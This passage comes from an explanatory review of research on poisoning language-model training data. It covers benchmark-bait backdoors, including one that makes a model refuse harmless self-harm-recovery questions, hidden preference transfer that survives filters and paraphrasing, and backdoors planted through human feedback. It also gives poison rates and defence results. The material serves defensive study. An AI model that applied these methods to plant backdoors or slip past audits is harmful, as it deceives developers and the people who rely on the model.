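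A blocked command would also give the developer text to search for in the training data. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, every poisoned document contains the same web address, so a search for that address would find them without influence scores. The provenance records could then show which sites the documents came from and what else the developer collected there. A similar search would find nothing in the data of Bouaziz and colleagues, which never contained the text that the model produces.

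## Fine-tuning data that preserves or raises benchmark scores

Web crawlers gather pretraining text in bulk, but developers usually choose a fine-tuning dataset because they expect it to improve the model at some task. An attacker who publishes poisoned fine-tuning data therefore has to give developers a reason to download it, and data that only preserves accuracy doesn't give them one.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that an attacker could poison instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. The poisoned examples taught a model to give the attacker's answer when a trigger appeared. Karlsen and Eilertsen, in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), described a model for security work that seemed to improve after fine-tuning but had picked up a significant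 bias. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the poisoned data both implants a backdoor and raises the model's score on a benchmark.

### A benchmark gain as bait

BenchDoor covers three tasks, each with its own trigger:

- **MMLU questions.** The trigger is a small change of format, with answer options labelled "(A)" instead of "A.". The backdoored model then picks the first option.
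- **Sentiment of tweets.** The trigger is any text about AI, which the model labels "negative".
- **FalseReject**, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics. The trigger is a request about topics such as recovering from self-harm or preventing overdoses, which the model refuses.

The simplest way to poison a developer's model is to publish a poisoned training set and leave the benchmark unchanged. An attacker who runs the benchmark can instead poison its test questions, which some developers train on to raise their scores. Other developers train on paraphrases of the questions written by a language model, and may first delete any that are too close to the originals. An attacker who controls both the training set and the benchmark can plant the same cue in both, such as an instruction whose exact wording indicates the position of the right answer.

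The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Each cell gives the benchmark gain in points, then the attack success rate.

| What the developer trains on | MMLU | Tweets | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set, clean benchmark | +2.3, 95.8% | +17.4, 99.7% | +37.3, 91.7% |
| Poisoned test questions | +40.3, 89.4% | +49.5, 100% | +22.1, 87.3% |
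| Paraphrased test questions | +35.4, 99.4% | +32.6, 100% | +20.2, 94.3% |
| Paraphrases with near-copies removed | +34.8, 99.4% | +30.0, 100% | +20.5, 90.3% |
| Poisoned training set that shares a cue with the benchmark | +36.4, 99.2% | +41.9, 100% | +29.9, 82.3% |

Gemma 3 4B, the other model, gained between 3.6 and 53.2 points, with success rates of at least 96.7%. The poison rates were 5% for MMLU, 10% for tweets and 2% for FalseReject. A lower rate can also work on tweets, where 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 gave a success rate of at least 99%. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between results mean little.

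The results with a clean benchmark are the most worrying because a gain of two or three points on MMLU looks like ordinary progress, whereas a score of 99% from a three-billion-parameter model suggests that it has seen the test. With a clean benchmark, the gain comes from the good examples in the dataset, since adding more poison made it smaller. For MMLU and tweets, the baseline model also had no extra fine-tuning, and almost any relevant dataset would improve on that. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiments don't show that a developer would choose this dataset over a clean competitor.

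When the benchmark's test questions are poisoned, learning the backdoor can raise a model's score, because the answer key contains the attacker's answers. If 10% of the tweets in the test are about AI and are labeled "negative", the gain can be up to 10 points.

A developer could have caught some of these backdoors by varying the test. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score little more than 25% on MMLU with parenthesised labels. For FalseReject, the clean benchmark left out the two target topics, so the model's refusals did not lower its score. Adding those topics and scoring them separately would reveal the refusals. Neither check requires access to the training data, but the developer has to think of the right format or topic.

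Paraphrasing the data removed the rare-token and invisible-character triggers almost every time, but it kept the parentheses and AI-topic triggers in over 99% of examples. A language model asked to preserve a question's meaning and format will also preserve a trigger that is part of either.

### Filters that look in the wrong direction

Wu and colleagues tested two filters on the poisoned data. One flags high-perplexity inputs, which are text that a language model predicts poorly. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the MMLU poisons and none of the others. In the MMLU training set, which has 20,000 examples including 1,000 poisons, it would flag about 980 examples, and about 28 of those would be poisons. A random sample of 980 examples would contain about 49.

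The other filter flags examples whose loss is still high after two training passes. Its ranking score, measured as for the neighbour check on image labels, was 0.029 for MMLU and 0.000 for the other tasks; guessing would score 0.5. The scores were this low because the model had learned the poisons better than the clean examples, much as the networks in the image experiments had. A filter that flagged low loss instead would score 0.971 and 1.000, which is close to perfect separation.

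The researchers mention reversing the filter as a possibility, but it may not work as well on other tasks. Every poisoned tweet has the same label, while the sentiment of real tweets is often debatable, so the real tweets' loss stays higher. On a task where the clean answers are also easy to predict, the gap in loss should shrink. An attacker who knew about the filter could vary the poisoned answers or add easy clean examples.

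### The same attack through preference pairs

BenchDoor was much weaker with DPO. The researchers took two supervised fine-tuned models and trained them on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the two responses gave similar information, but the chosen one also expressed a negative view of AI. The benchmark measured how well the models' responses did against the preferred responses in the original dataset.

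| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 30% | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 7% | +18.3 |

The models had nevertheless learned the preference. Before DPO, Pythia gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. After DPO, the figures were 98.7% for Pythia and 99.6% for Qwen.

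A likely explanation is that DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses' log probabilities. Suppose the attacker's response starts with a log probability of −60 and the other with −50. If training moves them to −62 and −75, the attacker's response becomes the more likely of the two, even though the model is less likely to write it than before. A defender who only samples responses could therefore underestimate how much the poison has changed the model.

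### Tracing poisoned summaries and unlearning them

Some fine-tuning attacks have no trigger. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies such attacks on models that summarise documents. The attacker alters only the summaries in the fine-tuning data, not the documents. An altered summary may reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or describe a demographic group unfairly. The usual measure of quality, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so one wrong name barely affects the score.

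If the developer has the fine-tuning data, the defence works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data.
2. Estimate how much each training example influences the loss on 1,000 clean documents. This uses the influence function described earlier, with an approximation that avoids inverting the Hessian.
3. Keep the 20% of examples with the largest influence, whether they raise or lower the loss.
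4. Flag those whose summaries fail any of four automatic checks, for reversed sentiment, toxicity, factual disagreement with the document and unequal treatment of groups.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to increase the loss on the flagged examples. This is training in reverse, with at most 50 small steps, and it stops early if ROUGE on clean documents falls below 95% of its original value.

The top 20% of the data contained 87–89% of the poisoned examples, and the top 10% contained 71–73%. The paper's tests go up to a poison rate of 50%, but at that rate the top 20% could contain at most 40% of the poisoned examples, so these figures must come from lower rates.

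Raw influence scores work here, although they did badly on poisoned images. Thota and Nilizadeh argue that pairing a positive document with a negative summary, for example, takes unusually large changes to the parameters. The lack of a trigger probably helps too, because this poison has to change ordinary summaries, and influence on the clean documents measures that change. A backdoor that left ordinary summaries alone might have little influence on those documents and never reach the top 20%.

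Of the examples the full method flags, 85–92% are poisoned. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and the checks catch all of the roughly 880 poisoned examples that reach the top 20%, they would also flag about 77 to 155 clean examples, a false positive rate of 0.9–1.7%.

Unlearning removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and ROUGE-1 fell by less than 0.006. Unlearning also restored 94–96% of the models' tendency to rephrase a document instead of copying from it, which the poisoning had weakened. The researchers estimated that unlearning takes a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for retraining.

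They also tried attacks designed to evade the defence by keeping influence scores moderate, mixing sentiment with toxicity, obscuring the gradients or spreading the poison across batches. Recovery fell only to 78–82%. However, the four checks correspond to the four kinds of poison in the experiments, and an attacker can use a different kind. For example, summaries that leave out criticism of one company could be factually consistent and polite and make no mention of demographic groups. The sentiment check flags only a complete reversal, so a shift from neutral to positive would pass.

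The method also needs clean documents. If the developer has none, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating low-influence training examples as clean. That is somewhat circular, because influence has to be measured against some set of documents. An attacker could also get poison into the trusted set by keeping its influence low.

A developer who has only the finished model can test its behaviour instead. The test makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as swapping letters or substituting synonyms, and counts how often the summary then leaves out what those sentences contained:

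sensitivity = (share left out after the changes − share left out before) / share left out before

A model that leaves out 20% of opening sentences normally and 25% after the changes scores 0.25. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones, apparently because poisoning made them rely more on the start of a document. The test flags a model that scores more than two standard deviations above the average of known clean models. It caught every poisoned model with no false positives, and still caught 95–98% under the adaptive attacks. But none of those attacks, as described, is designed to make the model less sensitive. Someone who trains and releases a poisoned model could include documents with altered openings in the training data, which might remove the signal.

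### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The summarisation test relies on a quirk of summaries, but a general-purpose assistant may do hundreds of tasks, and an attacker might poison only one of them. For example, the attacker could make the model mention a particular place whenever someone asks for a poem. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for this kind of poisoning by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model.

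The auditor starts with 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks. For each prompt, the base model generates up to 64 tokens. The auditor then runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and compares their predictions for each next token using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The three tasks with the largest average divergence go on to the next stage. These tasks are only candidates, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions and the auditor selects three tasks even when the model is clean.

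The auditor then samples responses from both models on the shortlisted tasks and looks for phrases of one to six words that appear in at least three of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's. A phrase must also contain a content word that was not in the prompt. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses on a task (120 of 200), the auditor reports poisoning.

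Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Detection rates rose with the attack's success rate, and clean models produced few false positives. Access to the models' internal activations did not improve detection over comparing predictions.

Coverage and attack success are both shares of the same responses, so an attack that succeeds half the time stays below the 60% detection threshold. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who wants a general leaning and doesn't need it in every answer. Spreading the content over many phrases would also help avoid detection. If a poisoned model names one of ten animals with equal frequency, each appears in only about 10% of responses.

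The audit can also miss common words. If the base model mentions London even once in its responses to a task, "London" by itself does not count as new, however often the fine-tuned model repeats it. The audit assumes that the 141 tasks include the poisoned one and that the base model is clean, because the comparison does not reveal a bias that both models share.

For similar reasons, the audit would probably miss at least two of the BenchDoor backdoors. The label "negative" is a normal answer in sentiment classification, so the base model would produce it too. The first option in an MMLU question is already in the prompt.

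### Poison in the supply chain for coding agents

A company that builds a coding agent may download a public model, fine-tune it on a public dataset and check the result on benchmarks. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could let an attacker run code on the machine where such an agent works.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks. *Kerkoporta* (2026) plants backdoors in Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, first through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on 100–200 tasks. It runs the models in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and measures stealth by comparing the models' scores on clean benchmarks with those of an unpoisoned model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) hides behaviour in an agent's weights that makes the agent secretly send data out through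 DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

The attacks security companies have observed used ordinary malicious files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites malicious pickle files on public model hubs. Pickle is a Python file format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. The security company StepSecurity analysed a June 2026 attack in which someone added configuration files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran the attacker's code when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake extension that gave an attacker lasting remote access. None of these attacks required poisoned training data, and defenders could find the malicious code by reading the files.

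Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes malware in a model's files from behaviour learned during training. Scanning the files can find the malware but not the learned behaviour. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that a backdoor in the weights looks like any other capability until its trigger appears.

That seems too pessimistic, because a defender can also test the model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed output when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code, which is closer to what an attacker would want from a coding agent. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one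 clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time, and it would flag hundreds of clean models on a public hub with thousands of them.

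## Phantom Transfer, a poison that survives filtering and paraphrasing

Developers often fine-tune one language model on text that another model wrote. They can search that text for triggers, false claims and abuse, and would normally consider it safe if they found none. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can still pass on the writing model's preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

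### A preference hidden in numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves owls. It then continues sequences of arbitrary numbers, and a program discards any output that contains anything else. A "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

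A person reading the numbers would find nothing about owls. But the method is seriously limited as an attack because it works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. When the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, the effect almost disappeared. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the victim's starting model, which is easy to get only if that model is public.

The effect of the same data also depends on how the student trains. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student with the smallest possible LoRA correction named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time. *Subliminal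 Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found strong transfer without it when they used 500,000 sequences.

### The same method with ordinary answers

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, replaced the numbers with answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They made each poisoned dataset in three steps:

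1. A teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answers the instructions. Its system prompt tells it to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and the user's message asks for as few words as possible.
2. A program deletes every answer that matches any of about 100 patterns linked to the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling".
3. Another model, GPT-5.1-mini, is told about the target and about subliminal learning. It rates each remaining answer three times for signs of the preference, and any rating above zero removes the answer.

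The remaining data looks like training data for a model that gives short answers, and it does have that effect. GPT-4.1's answers to a set of test questions averaged 273 characters before fine-tuning, 33 after training on poisoned data and 32 after training on a clean version of the same data. Unless stated otherwise, the poison rate was 100%, meaning that the biased teacher generated every example in the poisoned datasets.

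The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the UK. Draganov and colleagues asked each student roughly 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often the student named the target. Students trained on data made by Gemma-3 did so 51% of the time, averaged over four students and four targets, compared with less than 1% after clean training. With data made by GPT-4.1, the average was 37%. GPT-4.1 never produced effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because it would not take on the role.

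Unlike the number sequences, these answers transferred preferences across model families. When trained on text from Gemma-3, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time and OLMo-2, an open model from another developer, did so 74% of the time. But the strength of the effect was hard to predict. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in 12%. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the largest Gemma-3 model named the target at least 10 percentage points more often for 11 of them, and the two smaller models did so for six each.

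Whether the attack leaves test accuracy intact depends on the teacher. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1 scored 77% after training on clean answers from GPT-4.1 and 71–81% after training on poisoned ones. Three of the four attacks in this setup succeeded at least 90% of the time. With answers from Gemma-3, the same student scored 70% after clean training and 50–64% after poisoned training. The Gemma-3 student fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. Without a clean run for comparison, a developer might blame the low scores on training the model to answer in a few words.

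### What each filter knew

Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, each in a basic version and an informed one. The word-frequency filter calculates, for each word w,

ratio(w) = frequency of w in the suspect data / frequency of w in reference data

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The basic version uses the original Alpaca answers as its reference. The informed version uses clean short answers, so that the teacher's bias should be the only systematic difference.

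The other filter is a language-model judge. In the basic version, GPT-5.1-mini reads up to 1,000 examples, describes any suspicious themes and then checks every example for them. In the informed version, the researchers tell it the target, explain exactly how the attack works and list signs to look for.

These filters can catch other attacks. Both basic versions caught every example in a standard backdoor attack that used a fixed trigger word. An informed judge also caught all 1,035 examples in a reconstructed attack that encoded answers to multiple-choice questions as flower names, with no false positives. The table shows how many examples the filters flagged in the Phantom Transfer data made by Gemma-3, with ranges across the four targets.

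| Filter | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean short answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | – |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | – |

The basic word-frequency filter flagged poisoned examples at about the rate it flagged clean ones, and the basic judge flagged fewer of them. Many of the words that triggered the filter came from code formatting. The informed judge picked out only a few examples with a plausible link to the target, such as answers with British spellings.

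One reason is that the attacker had already used the same model to clean the data in step 3, so the informed judge was largely repeating that step and could be expected to find little. This advantage is realistic, since an attacker can run any public model and delete whatever it flags. But the result is weaker evidence about a judge that the attacker can't run, or one that is much more capable than the attacker's.

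### Success rates after each defence

The researchers also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer, and they tried four detectors that look for outlying representations. Three of these, activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, are familiar from image classifiers. The fourth, isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags points that become separated after few splits. Finally, they trained a classifier on real poisoned data for all four targets, data that an ordinary defender would not have.

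The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on what each defence left.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, informed | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Judge, basic | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Judge, informed | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
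| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single training run and about 50 questions. With so few questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, even without counting variation between training runs, so a 10-point gap between two cells is weak evidence of a real difference.

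Paraphrasing worked best overall, leaving an average success rate of 36% across all four students, compared with 56% after random removal and 48% after the informed judge. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate the fall from 76% to 24% on Reagan. Still, 36% is far above the clean rate. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the content, so a bias in which examples or qualities an answer mentions would survive it.

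The representation detectors had almost no chance of working, because they rely on separating a poisoned minority from a clean majority, and these datasets had no clean majority. The spectral method's signal, ε(1 − ε)δ², is zero when the poisoned share ε is 1, however large the shift δ. These results therefore don't show how well the detectors would work on a dataset that mixes clean and poisoned answers.

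The classifier sorted examples into five classes, clean and one for each of the four targets, and discarded everything it didn't label clean. Its accuracy on unseen examples was only 30–40%, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised pro-Stalin answers best, and Stalin was the only target for which it stopped the attack. For the UK it left 4,266 examples, and training on those still gave the attack a 36% success rate.

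### Why the poison rate matters

Filtering a wholly poisoned dataset can make it smaller, but every remaining example is still poisoned. In a mixed dataset, a filter that flags poisoned and clean examples at similar rates hardly changes the poisoned share. If half the examples were poisoned and a filter removed 5.1% of those and 3.6% of the clean ones, the poisoned share would fall from 50% to 49.6%.

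Phantom Transfer seems to depend on the poison rate. In Draganov and colleagues' Catholicism attack on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a rate of 40% in both cases. Souly and colleagues had found that their gibberish backdoor depended instead on the number of poisoned documents, and about 250 were enough regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

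The type of prompt also mattered. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, but the rate stayed below 20% with prompts of medium openness. The follow-up post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that a dataset of half open-ended poison and half clean answers had no effect. If that is right, the two mixtures with 40% poison may have had similar results partly because neither had much effect. Better evidence that the poison rate matters is that adding clean answers weakened poison that worked well on its own.

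A commenter on the post suggests that the two attacks differ because Souly's backdoor appears only with a rare trigger. The clean documents never contain that trigger, so training on them does little to undo the backdoor. Phantom Transfer changes the model's ordinary answers, and every clean example pushes those back towards normal.

This is the attack's most useful weakness for a defender. Mixing in enough trusted data should weaken the preference even if nobody can tell which examples are poisoned. An attacker who controls only a few hundred examples in a large dataset probably can't use the method. The attacker would have to supply most of the dataset, for example by publishing it whole or by controlling the teacher model.

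### How a preference could pass between models

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* attributes subliminal learning to entangled tokens. A model's output layer has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, which can include numbers. But Blank and colleagues cite a later finding that the preference still transfers when training excludes the entangled tokens. The explanation also depends on quirks of one model's weights, so it can't easily explain how a preference passes from Gemma to GPT-4.1.

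Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations because they train on similar text. Admiration for a politician, for example, goes with certain topics and turns of phrase, and a model from any family could pick up on them. This fits the findings that open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choices, have a greater effect and that the poison partly survives paraphrasing. The researchers have not identified which features of the text carry the preference.

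Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account based on log-linearity. Roughly, a system prompt shifts a model's log probabilities in a consistent direction, and many examples that each lean slightly in that direction can together teach a student the same shift. They use this to select pairs from an existing preference dataset. For a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺, a rejected response r⁻ and a system prompt s, the score is

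w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

where π is the probability the teacher gives a response. Suppose the preferred response has a log probability of −40 without the system prompt and −38 with it, and the rejected one has −42 and −41.5. The gap grows from 2 to 3.5, so w is 1.5. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with DPO. Feng and colleagues used this method with a prompt about loving owls and found that the preference transferred.

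The attacker makes such a dataset only by removing pairs from the original, without writing or relabelling any. Every remaining pair is genuine, so a filter that examines pairs one at a time would find nothing false, though a defender with the original dataset could compare the two.

Blank and colleagues argue that a student trained on number sequences learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference in activations with and without the system prompt. Removing it while the teacher wrote the numbers almost eliminated the transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best were generally those the vector could produce directly (correlation 0.75).

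Their account also explains why transfer fails between model families. A steering vector affects the numbers a model writes partly through features specific to that model, which leave traces that another model can't learn from. In ordinary prose, the vector could also have effects that any model could learn from, so the account might extend to Phantom Transfer.

Draganov and colleagues tested that by steering a smaller Gemma-3 teacher towards each target instead of giving it a system prompt. The teacher's answers were unfiltered and often praised the target openly. Yet students trained on them named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time in most settings, and never more than 26%. The researchers find this confusing and say that constructing the steering vector differently might work better.

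The dependence on the poison rate doesn't settle which account is right. If many small nudges add up and clean examples counteract them, the result should depend on the proportion of poisoned examples, whether the nudges come from shared associations, shifted log probabilities or a steering vector.

### Whether a reader could spot the dataset

Draganov and colleagues thought their samples looked benign but did not formally test human reviewers. Careful readers might do better than the filters. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in Phantom Transfer data, traces that people and language-model judges can often identify.

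In the discussion of an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the researchers describe giving Claude a dataset and asking whether and how it was poisoned, without mentioning subliminal learning. Claude was right in one of three cases, which was the pro-Stalin dataset. Readers had noticed that themes such as crushing dissent kept recurring in that dataset.

Judging a whole dataset is easier than judging one answer. Suppose a classifier labels 40% of pro-UK answers and 15% of clean ones as pro-UK. It would be a poor filter for individual answers, but it would flag about 400 of 1,000 answers from a fully poisoned dataset and about 150 of 1,000 from a clean one. The developer could then reject the entire dataset, which is the right response when all of it is poisoned. However, such a classifier needs examples of the attack, and a real defender doesn't know the target.

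### Audits after training

A developer can also question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues audited students trained on the pro-Reagan data in three ways. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being audited and another scores the conversation. They asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing is and what it is loyal to. For the open models, they also wrote the first words of an answer about loyalty or favourites and let the model complete it. GPT-5 then judged whether the answers to the direct questions and the completions showed anything suspicious.

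The researchers repeated the audits on models poisoned with a triggered version of the attack. Gemma-3 rewrote the prompts under a pro-Reagan system prompt and answered them under a pro-Catholic one, and the researchers mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The students then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Using Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan worked much worse.

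| Audit | Model | Standard attack | Triggered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri "needs attention" score, out of 10 | Four poisoned models | 6.2–7.8 | 6.2–7.8 |
| | Control | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Direct questions, "something is off" | GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| | Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| | OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| | Control | 30% | 10% |

Petri barely separated the poisoned models from the control. A custom prompt about favouritism or hidden triggers did not make its scores more reliable. Completing the model's answers gave mixed results. This method flagged the standard attack 60% of the time in Gemma-3 and 100% in OLMo-2, but it also flagged the control 40% of the time.

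Direct questioning looks much better against the standard attack. A 30% false positive rate would be too high for a single check, but a developer can repeat the check. If the repetitions were independent, a clean model with that rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of being flagged in at least eight of ten checks.

It's less certain that the judge was responding to the preference. It identified the problem as steered sentiment in at most 60% of evaluations for any model, and never for OLMo-2. The paper describes the control only as an unpoisoned Gemma-3 model. If that model had not also learned to give very short answers, the judge may have been reacting partly to the length of the answers. A control trained on the clean short answers would settle this.

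A simpler audit is to repeat the test used to measure the attack. A developer who asked the poisoned GPT-4.1 Mini for its favourite president 50 times would get "Reagan" in about three-quarters of the answers, and almost never from a cleanly trained model. The developer would have to think of asking about presidents, but could easily run a long list of questions about favourites on the model before and after fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing the two models' internal activations, which can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning, though they did not try this on their attack.

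To activate the triggered version, the developer would have to ask about religion and mention Reagan in the same question. None of the direct questions did both, and neither topic appeared in the judge's explanations.

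## Hidden triggers in human feedback data

Developers use human feedback to teach a language model which requests to refuse, so the people who supply it influence what the model will do. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator. The annotators in their scenario write prompts that invite harmful answers, read two responses to each and mark the safer one. The attacker adds a secret word to the end of each prompt they write and marks the more harmful response instead. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any that contain the word, even on subjects the attacker never wrote about.

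They simulated this with about 42,500 preference pairs published by Anthropic, adding the word to some prompts and flipping the labels. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer response the higher score.

| Poison rate | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the secret word added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
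| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 10% of the training pairs poisoned, the trigger word cut the reward model's accuracy from 73.3% to nearly 26.7%, the level it would reach if the word reversed every judgement. With 0.5% poisoned, or 212 pairs, the word already made the model prefer the harmful response more often than not. Accuracy on clean pairs never fell below that of the unpoisoned model.

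The language model was much harder to corrupt. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when at least 5% of the pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned. However, 3% was enough if training went through the prompts twice. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but then the backdoor worked mostly on that topic.

### Why the language model needs more poison

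Reinforcement learning raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the reward, the best possible model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

The odds of a harmful answer over a safe one grow by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the starting model obeys a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts. For it to obey half the time, the gap must be about 6.9β. A reward model that only slightly prefers the harmful answer won't produce a gap that large. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap widened as they added more poisoned data.

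The language model also has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. At this stage the language model writes its own responses, so the attacker can't supply one. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 425 prompts contain the trigger word. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would probably give none if it answered each of those prompts once.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason: RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels anyway because honest annotators often disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same noise did not protect the reward model.

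The attack also depends on the developer reusing the reward model's training prompts for reinforcement learning. If the developer instead collected new prompts from people who didn't know the secret word, the word would not appear in them, and the language model would have little chance to learn its effect.

### A reward model that passes its test

The reward models in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also kept their accuracy on clean pairs. The attacker uses no trigger and wants the model to mention a chosen company or group favourably, or unfavourably, in as many answers as possible. To do this, the attacker adds pairs in which a response with the desired mention is preferred to an ordinary one, and pairs that penalise mentions in the opposite tone.

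On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 71.8% with or without the poison, which made up 4.6% of the data. But the poisoned model preferred a response with the desired mention to the one people had originally chosen in 88% of comparisons, up from 22% without the poison. On a larger dataset of Reddit answers, 1% poison raised that figure from 65% to 90% and changed accuracy on clean pairs by 0.1 points.

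Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 responses to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those. The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In 10 of the 12 combinations with a favourable tone, at least 95% of the final answers contained the desired mention. A developer who read a few answers would notice a soft-drink company turning up in all of them, even though the reward model's test score looked normal.

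One suggested defence is to train the reward model and the language model on data from different sources. When a clean reward model selected from the poisoned language model's early responses, it selected few that mentioned the target. It began to select them only once most of the responses mentioned it, so the defence has to be in place from the start.

### Choosing which pairs to flip

DPO has no separate reward model, so poisoned pairs act directly on the language model. An attacker who chose pairs at random had to poison 4–5% of them, about as much as with Rando and Tramèr's method. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who chose the pairs carefully needed only 0.5%, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs.

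The attacker first trains a model on the clean data and scores each pair by

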